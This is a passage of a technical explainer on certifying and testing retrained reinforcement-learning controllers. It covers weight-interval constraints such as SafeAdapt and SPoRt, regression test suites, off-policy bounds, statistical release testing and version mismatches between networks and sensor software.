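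After each retraining step, the program projects the weights onto the region, moving them to the nearest point inside it. If the region is a box, the program only has to clip each weight to its own limits.

The guarantee depends only on where the weights end up, so it holds for any training algorithm and any new data, even if an attacker chose the data. In the two-position example, an attacker could add false records that reward a right turn at A. These could push w1 up to 0.35 and w2 up to −0.4, but d at A would still be −0.05, and the machine would go straight. The attacker could still stop the controller from learning its new task. The guarantee assumes the attacker can't change the clipping program or the data used for the original proof.

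If the network must keep its behaviour on several old tasks, the engineer can compute a region for each and restrict training to the overlap. The overlap can only shrink with each added task, so later tasks may be harder to learn.

### The number of examples needed

An engineer usually has only a sample of the old task's inputs, so the average in the definition is an estimate. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues allow for this with a safety margin. If φ is always between 0 and 1, the worst-case average on N independent examples has to be at most

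δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

The true average then stays within δ with confidence 1 − β. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent wrong answers and the confidence is 95 per cent. With 100 examples, the margin is 12.2 percentage points, so no network can pass. The margin falls to 3.9 points with 1,000 examples and 1.2 points with 10,000. The engineer should use fresh examples for this check, because a box chosen to fit one sample may do worse on other inputs.

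Even an exact average can hide a rare hazard, just as a limit on average cost can.

### Large regions and useful regions

The search for the largest box has the same weakness in real networks as in the two-position example. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the boxes kept growing as the search went on, but that those found early were best for learning the next task. The search tends to widen the limits for weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the next task stay almost fixed. The researchers therefore save boxes at regular intervals and stop the search early.

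Some information about the next task helps a great deal. In one test, a network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then two more. With its weights confined to an ordinary box, it reached only 20 per cent accuracy on the second pair. Freezing the 5 per cent of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised this to about 39 per cent. When the researchers used a small sample of the second pair to decide which weights needed room to change, and froze the other 82.5 per cent, accuracy rose to about 73 per cent. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points for the versions with frozen weights.

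Deep networks are harder to certify because interval bounds become looser with each layer. A change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the search may leave the early layers almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept a large pretrained network fixed in their tests with photographs and text, and certified only the small classifier on top of it.

An earlier method, InterContiNet (*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022), instead starts with a large box. After learning a task, it shrinks the box until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy. The box for each new task must lie inside the previous one.

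In a test with pictures of clothing, the network was 95.3 per cent accurate after the first task. With the share set to 95 per cent, its accuracy on that task could not fall below about 90.5 per cent. With the share set to 5 per cent, the guaranteed minimum was less than 5 per cent, although the actual accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. A higher share shrank the box faster and left less room to learn later tasks.

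After all five clothing tasks, InterContiNet had an average accuracy of 92.7 per cent, compared with 92.1 per cent for elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which only penalises changes to important weights. The guarantee therefore did not lower accuracy relative to EWC in this test. Both methods were less accurate than a network trained on all five tasks at once, which reached 96.4 per cent.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that InterContiNet's boxes often collapse, leaving the network unable to adapt. Training on two digit tasks, including calculating the box, also took longer with InterContiNet, at 70 seconds compared with 43 seconds for their own method. Ordinary training took 16 seconds.

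### SafeAdapt

For a controller, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, replace the average with a condition that must hold in every safety-critical state. Their method, SafeAdapt, has four steps:

1. List every safety-critical state in the old task, with its safe actions. An action counts as unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to a forbidden state, such as a hole in the ice.
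2. Check that the original network meets the safety condition in every listed state. If it doesn't, the method stops, because a region around an unsafe network can't be safe.
3. Search for the largest box of weights in which the safe actions together have a probability above M/(1 + M) in every listed state. M is the largest number of safe actions in any of these states.
4. Retrain the network with an ordinary algorithm and clip every weight to the box after each step.

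The threshold ensures that the most probable action is safe. Suppose M is 2, so the threshold is 2/3. If two safe actions together have a probability above 2/3, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3. The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1/3, so none of them can be the most probable action.

Below the threshold, the total probability of the safe actions doesn't determine whether the most probable action is safe. If the two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and the unsafe one has 0.40, the safe total is 0.60 and the most probable action is safe. If the probabilities are instead 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises to 0.61, but the most probable action is unsafe. SafeAdapt rejects both networks, so it can exclude weights that are safe.

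In the two-position example, A is the only safety-critical state and going straight is its only safe action, so M is 1 and the threshold is 1/2. If d is the difference between the scores of the two actions, going straight has a probability above 1/2 exactly when d is below 0. This is the same condition as before, that a1 + a2 must be below 1.

Anisimov and colleagues prove that every network in the box chooses a safe action in every listed state. Clipping keeps the network in the box, so it chooses safe actions in those states after every training step.

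### Results on small grids

The experiments used two simple games. In Frozen Lake, the controller has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole, which ends the episode. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect the safe apples and avoid the poisoned ones. Each game has a second task with the hazards in different places. Anisimov and colleagues first trained the networks until they were safe in every critical state of the first task, then retrained them on the second task. The table gives averages over ten random seeds.

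| Game and method | Safe critical states, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 4×4, before retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained retraining | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple 5×5, before retraining | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
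| Unconstrained retraining | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

After unconstrained retraining on Frozen Lake, the share of critical states that were safe was 0.88 with every seed. On a 4×4 grid, that must mean seven out of eight. Losing a single safe state therefore made nine out of ten episodes unsafe, presumably because the controller's usual route went through it.

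In Poisoned Apple, the networks also became unsafe in some critical states, but none of them took an unsafe action in those states during the test. An owner who watched only the test episodes would have seen no safety problem. The same networks could collect a poisoned apple if they started somewhere else.

SafeAdapt's perfect scores for old-task safety follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the program works as intended. Its new-task scores are more informative, since they show that the box left enough room to learn the task as well as unconstrained retraining did. The comparison with EWC is less conclusive because Anisimov and colleagues list only one penalty strength for it, and another might have preserved more safe behaviour.

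They also tested larger versions of Frozen Lake, with the holes in a different pattern.

| Layout and method | Safe critical states, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, unconstrained | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4×4, EWC | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4×4, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6, unconstrained | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
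| 6×6, EWC | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, unconstrained | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The paper reports ten seeds for these tests too, but ten runs that each succeed or fail can't average 0.12 or 0.88. The figures for the 8×8 grid fit eight runs, with SafeAdapt failing to learn the new task in one of them. That failure is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good controller for the new task, or that the updated controller can still do the old one. On the 6×6 grid, SafeAdapt's networks never fell into a hole on the old task, but one in five no longer reached the goal.

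### Conditions for the guarantee

SafeAdapt needs a complete list of safety-critical states, so the states and actions must be finite. A program can produce the list from a simple rule, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". Listing the states is easy on an 8×8 grid but impractical for a controller with ten finely divided sensor readings. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous states to future work.

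The rule also checks only one step ahead, and SafeAdapt requires at least one safe action in every listed state. For a machine that can't stop quickly, the engineer would have to mark actions as unsafe well before the danger, as a shield's backward calculation does. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the list of unsafe actions from a shield.

The proof covers only controllers that always take the top-scoring action. At A, the retrained two-position controller has d = −0.15. If it instead chose actions at random, with scores converted into probabilities in the usual way, it would turn right about 46 per cent of the time. This matters if the owner retrains the machine where the old hazards are still present, because training normally involves random actions.

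The guarantee does not cover hazards that exist only in the new task. In Frozen Lake, the network can learn about the new holes by falling into them. A real machine would need a shield at the new site or training in a simulator.

The old rules still apply when they no longer make sense. If the owner fills in the drop at A and wants the machine to turn right there, no controller in the box can do so. Unlike the two-position machine, the Frozen Lake network receives the task number as an input, so it can avoid this conflict by learning different actions for the same square in different tasks.

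Finally, the proof has to match the readings and weights the machine uses. The box (0.85, 0.10) is safe for the ideal readings (1, 1) at A. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, the highest d in the box is 0.35 · 1.1 − 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.025, so some controllers in it could turn right. Reducing a2 to 0.05 lowers the highest d to −0.02 and makes the whole box safe again.

Rounding the weights can also take them outside the box. If the machine's computer stores only multiples of 0.5, w1 rounds from 0.35 to 0.5, which exceeds its limit. With multiples of 0.25, it becomes 0.25 and stays inside. An engineer can check this by comparing each rounded weight with its limits, which is much quicker than a new proof. Rounding errors during the calculation still need a separate margin.

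### Limiting action probabilities instead of weights

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, also set a limit before retraining, but on the controller's action probabilities. They start with a base policy that draws its actions at random and run it many times to obtain an upper bound, ε, on the chance of a violation in one episode. The new policy may then give each action at most α times its probability under the base policy in the same state.

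The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the machine's responses. The responses follow the same probabilities under both policies, and each action is at most α times as likely under the new one. After T decisions, any given run is therefore at most α^T times as likely as before. This includes every run with a violation, so the new policy's chance of a violation is at most

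ε · α^T

This bound grows very quickly with the length of the episode. The table assumes that ε is 0.9 per cent for every length.

| Decisions per episode | α = 1.001 | α = 1.01 | α = 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.92% | 1.1% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 2.4% | no guarantee |
| 1,200 (one minute at 20 per second) | 3.0% | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit and avoid a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave the bound of 0.9 per cent. To keep T small, they made the robot decide a tenth as often and limited each episode to 21 decisions. With α = 1.12, the average successful episode shortened by only 2.1 per cent, from 14.0 to 13.7 steps, while the bound on violations rose to about 10 per cent. At α = 1.25, the bound reached 100 per cent and no longer guaranteed anything.

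The robot was much safer in tests than the theoretical bound suggests. At each value of α tested up to 1.25, 1,000 runs gave an upper bound of about 2.5 per cent on the chance of a violation. When Cloete and colleagues trained the new policy with the limit in place, this upper bound was still about 2.5 per cent at α = 100, and successful episodes were 14.3 per cent shorter. When they instead applied the limit only after training, to a policy that had learned to drive straight at the goal, its average path at α = 100 went through the hazard. Getting these results requires running the new policy, whereas the theoretical bound is available before retraining starts.

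Unlike SafeAdapt, SPoRt needs no list of states or unsafe actions, and it works with continuous states. Its bound covers whole episodes of the new policy, provided the starting conditions and the machine's dynamics stay the same. Cloete and colleagues also give a version for when these change, but it requires a limit on how much more likely any starting state or machine response can become.

SPoRt limits changes in every state because it has no information about which actions are dangerous. Suppose the base policy for the two-position machine turns right with probability 0.01 at A and 0.05 at B. With α = 1.12, the new policy can turn right with probability at most 0.0112 at A and 0.056 at B. It therefore can't learn to turn right reliably at B, even though the turn is harmless there. If the base policy never turns right at B, the new one can't either, whatever α is.

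## Testing an updated controller before release

A certified region covers only the hazards the engineer listed, and a proof over all inputs is often infeasible for a large network. Most owners therefore also test an updated controller by running it in chosen situations and checking whether it breaks a rule. These tests give direct evidence only about the situations they include, so a good result means little unless the engineer knows how those situations were chosen.

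### How engineers generate test cases

A scenario suite is a stored collection of test cases. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a case as a starting state plus a number that fixes every random event in the simulator. A rule called the test oracle checks the record of the run and returns pass or fail. The controller always takes its top-scoring action, so repeating a case should give the same result.

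Engineers can test a controller on random cases or search for cases it handles badly. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool that supports both. It lets an engineer set the starting state, change the controller's readings or surroundings before and after each step, and record the run. They tried three methods on a publicly available controller that lands a simulated spacecraft, varying only the initial force on the craft. One method drew forces at random, an evolutionary search varied the forces that had given the lowest rewards, and a fuzzing method mostly varied forces to which the outcome was sensitive.

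The controller landed safely in most cases. The evolutionary and fuzzing searches each found particular clusters of failures, while random testing showed that the controller was especially unsafe when the force pushed the craft down and to the right. An engineer who used only one method would have got an idea of the controller's weaknesses that depended on which method it was.

Gross and colleagues also used a test that doesn't require knowing the correct action. They made a case easier and checked that the controller still passed. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, an easier case starts with the pole closer to upright. They found over 100 cases where the controller succeeded from the harder start but failed from the easier one. Gimitest can't yet run tests in parallel, and they haven't tried it with external simulators such as CARLA.

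### Why an old suite can miss new faults

A search usually looks for failures of one controller, so the cases it finds may not make the next one fail. With its original weights, the two-position machine turns right at A only if its readings sum to less than 0. A search would therefore store cases such as (−1, −1), which could occur if someone wired both sensors the wrong way round. After retraining at B, the weights are (0.7, −0.5) and d at these readings is −0.2, so the machine goes straight and passes. But it now steers into the drop at the ordinary readings (1, 1), which the search did not store because the original controller handled them correctly.

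Betten and colleagues measured how well test cases transfer between networks. They trained more than 100 networks on each of four simplified Atari games and counted a case as a failure if the game ended within ten steps. A fuzzing program collected at least 20,000 failures of the best network in each game. The researchers then selected test suites from these failures, using either one network or 15, and ran 20 other strong networks on those suites.

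| Game | Failure rate of other networks, suite chosen with one network | Increase with 15 networks, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42.1% | about 5 |
| Breakout | 23.5% | about 17 |
| Seaquest | 49.8% | about 10 |
| Space Invaders | 87.7% | about 6 |

In Breakout, the other networks passed more than three quarters of the cases that the best network had failed, but in Space Invaders they failed most such cases. An owner therefore can't assume that old failure cases will be useful for testing a new network without trying them on several networks.

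Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, works as follows:

1. It takes a candidate case from any generator and runs a set of different networks on it.
2. The case's difficulty score is the share of networks that fail, or 0 if they all fail.
3. It assigns the case to a cell according to how much the networks' observations vary and how confident the networks are in their choices.
4. It keeps only the most difficult case in each cell.

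The cells stop the suite from filling up with near-copies of one hard case. When Betten and colleagues kept the 2,500 most difficult cases in Space Invaders without using cells, the networks encountered an average of 2.3 different observations per case, compared with about 31 with cells. Adding networks to the selection set made the suites harder, but each extra network helped less, while the computation required rose in proportion to the number of networks.

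Cases that every network fails score 0, which removes impossible ones. This matters because in Space Invaders, only 38 per cent of the cases could be passed by at least one network, and Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the others have no solution. But every network might also fail a case because they all share a fault, so an engineer testing a dangerous machine should examine these cases before discarding them. The score also favours common weaknesses. A case that 14 of 15 networks pass gets a low score, even though the one failure could reveal a fault that an update has introduced.

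These networks were trained separately with the same method, not as successive versions of one controller. A retrained network starts from its predecessor's weights and may share more of its faults, so the percentages may not apply to updates.

### Shortening a large suite

An engineer comparing many candidate controllers may not have time to run every test case on each. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, a method that chooses a few cases whose weighted average score predicts the score on the full set. The engineer first runs some existing controllers on every case. RPOSST then treats the choice as a game in which one player picks the cases and their weights, and an opponent picks the controllers for which the short test is most wrong. The opponent can also change how much each case counts in the full test, because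 priorities may later change. In the experiments, RPOSST minimised the average error over the worst 1 per cent of combinations of controller and full-test weighting.

In the racing game Gran Turismo, RPOSST reduced the full pool of races against 46 opponents to races against two. It picked the same pair in 90 of 100 repetitions with different sets of controllers. One opponent won about half of its races. The other was weaker, which helped separate the worst controllers from the rest. The same three controllers ranked highest whether they were tested against these two opponents or all 46.

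The guarantee holds for later controllers only if the existing ones cover the range of behaviour the later ones will show. An update that introduces a new kind of fault may fall outside this range. All the methods that Morrill and colleagues compared made larger errors when the score included a penalty for collisions than when it counted only wins.

A short test can also predict the average score well but miss a hazard. Suppose a pool has 100 equally weighted cases and a controller fails only the one at A, where it drives off the edge every time. It scores 99 per cent on the full pool and 100 per cent on a short test without A, so the short test's error is only one point. RPOSST lets the engineer specify cases that the short test must include, such as the one at A.

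### Comparing the old and new versions

An engineer who looks only at the total can miss a new fault, even if the test suite is complete and the old and new controllers both run the same, say, 1,000 cases.

| | New controller passes | New controller fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old controller passes | 930 | 20 |
| Old controller fails | 25 | 25 |

The pass rate rises from 95.0 to 95.5 per cent, but the new controller fails 20 cases that the old one passed. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) warns about this effect in tests of learned world models, networks that predict how their surroundings will change. It also recommends running each case under several settings, because a model may pass with one number of video frames and fail with another.

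*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that compares successive versions of text classifiers on a fixed test set. In 81 comparisons across nine test profiles and three updates, the tool flagged 16 regressions, meaning behaviour that had become worse, and 11 were serious enough to block a release. Some retrained versions were more accurate but more easily confused by superficial changes to the text. Quantization caused only one flagged regression. These figures are for classifiers, so they don't predict the rate for controllers, whose mistakes can also lead them into new situations.

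Once the old and new controllers choose different actions, their machines are in different states, so comparing later actions step by step is not very informative. An engineer can instead give both networks the same recorded states and compare the actions they propose. To see the consequences of those actions, the engineer also has to run each version separately from the same starting state and compare the outcomes.

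As with proofs that compare two networks, a disagreement between versions isn't necessarily a fault, and both versions can choose the same unsafe action. The comparison helps an engineer find behaviour to examine, but the engineer still needs a safety rule to decide whether that behaviour is acceptable.

### When no second version exists

Software engineers call this kind of comparison differential testing. In *Learning from the Test*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) applied it when there was only one controller. They searched for the controller's failures for two hours and kept all the runs. They then trained a second network, the challenger, on these runs and searched for starting states from which it earned more reward than the original. With the best type of challenger, they found an average of 2,518 such states per task. Most of their work concerns performance, but they also measured how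 fine-tuning the original network on the challenger's better runs affected safety.

| Task | Success rate in 100 ordinary runs | Failures found by search | Known failures left after fine-tuning | Failures found by a new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 97% | 77.4 | 0 | 0 |
| MountainCar | 99% | 167.2 | 0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | 93% | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
| Hopper | 97% | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
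| Walker2D | 95% | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

The failure counts are averages over repeated searches. In MountainCar, the fine-tuned network passed every known failure case, but a new search still found about 37 failures. In Walker2D, a simulated walking robot, known failures fell by 98 per cent, but failures found by a new search fell by only 58 per cent. The known cases overstated the improvement, probably because the fine-tuned network had learned from the same runs. An engineer who adds old failures to the training data should therefore expect the next version to do better on them than on other cases.

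Not all of these failures would be accidents. In MountainCar, for example, the car fails if it doesn't reach the top of a hill within 200 steps.

If the environment is random, one run of each version isn't enough to compare them, because either could fail by chance. In a test with random wind, He, Shi and colleagues ran each network five times from every starting state and reported a difference only if a statistical test gave a p-value below 0.05. Comparing two identical controllers from 1,000 starting states could still produce about 50 false alarms at this threshold. An engineer should repeat the runs for any flagged state before concluding that the update caused the difference.

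### Replaying past incidents

*Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes a check that Amazon runs on every updated policy in its Alexa voice assistant before it goes into use. The policy chooses which service should handle a user's request. When users report a serious mistake, engineers quickly add a hand-written rule, or hot-fix, that overrides the policy for similar requests. They also save examples of the mistake and of the behaviour the users wanted.

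The check runs the updated policy on these examples. The policy fails if it makes any choice other than a recorded correct one, but where the example records a mistake, it fails only if it repeats that mistake. A second calculation estimates how likely the request is to reach the policy rather than a hot-fix.

The hot-fix plays much the same part as a shield, but its conditions can depend on the policy's output. An update may change that output so that the hot-fix no longer applies, and the old mistake returns. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the certainty of a failure, C, with the probability that the policy will handle the request, Q. The chance that both happen is at least

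C + Q − 1

If C is 0.99 and Q is 0.05, this minimum is 0.04, so the hot-fix will probably catch the failure. If Q rises to 0.99, the minimum rises to 0.98. The check blocks an update when the minimum exceeds a set threshold, and engineers must then repair the hot-fix.

Ahuja and colleagues chose the lowest possible value for the chance to avoid blocking updates unnecessarily. The true chance could be as high as the smaller of C and Q. If both are 0.5, it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, so a test for a dangerous machine should use the highest possible value.

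They also trained the policy on two thirds of about 50 saved examples. This corrected 70 per cent of its failures on the training examples, with no significant effect on other requests. The policy also handled the remaining third correctly, but those examples came from the same incidents as the training ones, so this is little evidence that it would avoid new kinds of mistake. Saved examples can also become obsolete, and Ahuja and colleagues found it hard to decide when to remove them.

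### Logging proposed and executed actions

The Alexa check separates what the policy would choose from what the user would get. A test of a shielded controller also has to separate the network's chosen action from the action taken after shielding. Otherwise, the shield can hide a change in the network, or testers can mistake a change in the shield for one in the network.

| Proposed action compared with the old version | Executed action | What the engineer should examine |
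|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Whether the shared action is safe |
| Different | Same | Whether the machine now depends on the shield |
| Same | Different | The shield, its inputs and its timing |
| Different | Different | Whether the change was intended and is safe |

After retraining at B, the two-position machine's behaviour at A belongs in the second row. In the third row, the network's choice hasn't changed, so retraining it again wouldn't address the cause.

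The point where the engineer attaches the logging program determines whether it records actions before or after the shield corrects them. Gimitest's functions run just before and after the simulator's step, so they record the corrected action if the shield is a separate program ahead of the simulator, but the uncorrected action if the shield is built into the step. The engineer therefore needs to record the action both before and after the shield.

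### How many failure-free runs are enough

To estimate an accident rate, an engineer needs cases that represent ordinary use. Suppose a controller fails in a share p of episodes and the test draws n independent episodes. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)^n

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability per episode, p, is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs to run enough episodes that a controller with p of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without failure. This gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 failure-free episodes. If each lasts one minute, the test takes 500 hours on one machine. A faster simulator saves time, but the result then applies only to the simulated machine.

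A safe controller can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000 episodes, a tenth of the allowed rate, it has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 30,000 episodes without a failure. At 1 in a million, the chance is 97 per cent.

The engineer has to fix the stopping rule before the first episode, because extending the test after a failure makes it easier to pass. A test planned in advance to allow one failure needs about 47,400 episodes. Suppose instead that the engineer accepts a controller with no failures in 30,000 episodes, but after one failure continues to 47,400 and accepts the controller if there are no more. The chance of passing a controller with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 then rises from 5 to about 7.6 per cent.

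### Errors add up over repeated releases

The 5 per cent chance of error applies to a single test. If an owner tests ten releases at this level, the chance of accepting at least one controller that exceeds the limit could be as high as 50 per cent. It would be about 40 per cent if all ten controllers slightly exceeded the limit and the tests were independent.

*Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects a bound for an algorithm that repeatedly accepts new policies. The original paper gave the total error over k rounds as 2δ, where δ is the error allowed in each round. The correct bound is kδ. Thomas adds that nobody had shown whether the slightly smaller bound for independent tests applies, because the rounds share some data.

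To keep the total at 5 per cent over ten releases, the owner can allow 0.5 per cent for each. Each release then needs ln(0.005)/ln(0.9999), or about 53,000, failure-free episodes.

This plan leaves none of the error allowance for an eleventh release. An owner who doesn't know how many updates there will be can use Dejavu's method, which gives the first update half of the allowance and each later update a smaller share than the one before.

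| Release | Episodes with equal shares for ten releases | Episodes with shrinking shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53,000 | 36,900 |
| 2 | 53,000 | 47,900 |
| 5 | 53,000 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 53,000 | 77,000 |
| All ten | 530,000 | 626,000 |

The shrinking shares require about 18 per cent more testing over ten releases, but the owner can keep releasing updates indefinitely without exceeding the 5 per cent total.

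### Testing a new controller on old recordings

*High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), describes how to bound a new controller's expected return before it runs the machine, using data recorded from other controllers. Their *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, published the same year, uses such bounds to decide whether to accept a new controller. The user sets a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the chance that the algorithm returns a controller below that minimum is at most δ.

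As in Dejavu, the estimate multiplies each recorded run's return by an importance weight, which is how many times as likely the new controller is to take the run's actions as the controller that produced the run. The average of these weighted returns is the new controller's estimated performance.

In a safety test, it matters whether the engineer counts failures or successes. Suppose the old two-position controller turns right at A with probability 0.01 and the new one does so with probability 0.5. A recorded right turn then has a weight of 50, and going straight has a weight of about 0.505. The new controller's true fall rate is 50 per cent.

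| Recording of 100 visits to A | Fall rate estimated from weighted falls | Safe-passage rate estimated from weighted passages |
|---|---|---|
| One fall | 50% | 50% |
| No falls | 0% | 50.5% |

The old controller has a 37 per cent chance of making 100 visits without a fall. If it does, estimating the new controller's fall rate by counting falls in those recordings makes it look perfectly safe. Counting safe passages avoids this, because an action missing from the recordings adds nothing to the estimated success rate. A lower bound on return therefore suits a safety test if the return is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one. If the return also includes a reward for speed, a faster but more dangerous controller may pass.

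Another set of recordings would give a different average, so the estimate alone isn't a bound. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) lists three ways to allow for this. A concentration inequality holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but it can require a wide margin when the weights are large. Student's t-test needs a smaller margin but assumes that averages follow a normal distribution, which may be false when a few runs have huge weights. For this reason, the paper's term for policies that pass the t-test is "semi-safe". A bootstrap recalculates the average on many random resamples of the recordings.

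*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a bootstrap to decide whether to update a driving controller. A candidate replaces the current policy only if the lower bound on its performance on test data is higher than the current policy's estimated performance. That estimate has no margin for error, so if it is too low, a worse candidate may replace the current policy.

Long runs are the main obstacle. Suppose the new controller always takes its top-scoring action, and the old one took the same action with probability 0.9 at each step. After 20 steps, 12 per cent of the old runs match the new controller. After 100 steps, only about 1 in 37,600 does, and every other run has a weight of zero. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) cites a proof that the amount of data these methods need can grow exponentially with the length of the task. Old recordings are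 therefore most useful for short tasks and small changes in behaviour.

### A test that may return no controller

Seldonian algorithms build the acceptance test into training. The user defines the unwanted behaviour and the maximum probability δ of returning a solution that shows it. The algorithm uses one part of the data to find a candidate and keeps the other part for this test. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found" instead of the candidate.

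A test can reject a safe candidate if there is too little data. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 failure-free runs. With only 200 runs, the test must reject every candidate, even one that never fails.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) distinguishes strict Seldonian algorithms, which keep the error rate at or below δ, from quasi-Seldonian ones, which do so only approximately. It recommends quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a compromise because strict ones often need an impractical amount of data. An approximation may be acceptable for a moderate error rate but is harder to justify for very rare accidents, because the data contain few examples of them.

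"No solution found" usually means the old controller stays in use, which is safe only if that controller is still safe. If the owner retrained it because a worn motor had made it dangerous, whoever authorises releases may have to stop the machine.

### Why a test set wears out

The calculations for failure-free runs assume that nobody used the test cases to build the controller. After a failed test, engineers naturally study the failures and retrain the controller on them. The next version may pass because it has learned those cases, as the fine-tuned MountainCar network had, even though its true failure rate may hardly have changed. Passing the same 30,000 cases then no longer gives 95 per cent confidence.

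An owner who never trains on the test cases can still get a pass by testing enough candidates. If 20 candidates each fail in just over 1 in 10,000 episodes and each gets a fresh test, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

A hidden test set becomes less reliable with each use, by an amount that depends on what the engineers learn from it. Suppose they see only an overall "pass" or "fail". They might then build one of two controllers after each test, so over ten releases there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 possible controllers. Dividing the 5 per cent error among all of them requires about 99,000 failure-free cases, which the owner could reuse for all ten releases instead of drawing 530,000 new ones. But if the engineers learn which case failed, each failure could lead to any of thousands of different controllers, and the calculation no longer applies.

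Zhou, Yang and colleagues' survey of self-improving robots requires an evaluator that the updating procedure cannot read, train on or modify. Alteron stores a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters its test set. The hash can show that the set is the same as last time, but someone could still have trained on it.

A fixed test set also becomes outdated as the machine meets new situations. Adding cases makes old and new scores incomparable, so Zhou, Yang and colleagues suggest either retesting earlier versions or keeping a fixed subset for comparison. An owner needs one collection of known failures, which engineers can study and reuse freely to check that old faults haven't returned, and another of hidden or newly drawn cases, because only those can support a claim about the failure rate.

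### What a search for rare failures can establish

If a controller fails in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, random testing takes 10,000 episodes on average to find one failure. A search can find one much sooner by concentrating on difficult states, which gives the engineer something to repair. But the number of failures it finds isn't a failure rate, because the search returns to dangerous areas far more often than the machine would in ordinary use. The MountainCar network succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs, yet searches found an average of 167 failures.

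A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The new searches found none in the fine-tuned CartPole network, but an engineer can't put the cases they tried into the formula for failure-free runs, because the searches didn't draw those cases from ordinary use. The result shows only that these searches didn't find a fault in the time allowed.

An engineer can test dangerous situations more often than they normally occur and still estimate the overall failure rate by accounting for how common they are. Suppose the two-position machine visits A in 1 per cent of episodes and can't fail at B. To show that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the engineer only needs to show that the machine fails in less than 1 per cent of episodes that include a visit to A. This takes 299 such episodes without a failure, instead of 30,000 ordinary ones.

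The saving depends on how often the machine visits A and on every other situation being safe, and the test checks neither. If A comes up in 10 per cent of episodes at a new site, the same 299 episodes support a limit of only 1 in 1,000. If the machine can also fall at a third position that nobody has listed, the episodes support no overall limit.

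## Releasing and withdrawing an updated controller

Test results for an updated network apply only to the set-up used in the test. On the machine, the network works with a program that processes the sensor readings, a shield, a monitor that watches for danger, and a backup controller that can take over. A change to any of these can make the others unsafe, so the owner has to check and release them as one version.

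### Two safe versions that can't be mixed

Suppose the two-position machine has the cautious weights (0.35, −0.5) and goes straight at A. Its owner installs new sensor software that reports the second feature at A as 0.5 instead of 1, then retrains the network to match. The new weights are (0.35, −1.0).

| Weights | Sensor software | Readings at A | d at A | Action at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | (1, 1) | −0.15 | straight |
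| new | new | (1, 0.5) | −0.15 | straight |
| old | new | (1, 0.5) | 0.10 | right, into the drop |
| new | old | (1, 1) | −0.65 | straight |

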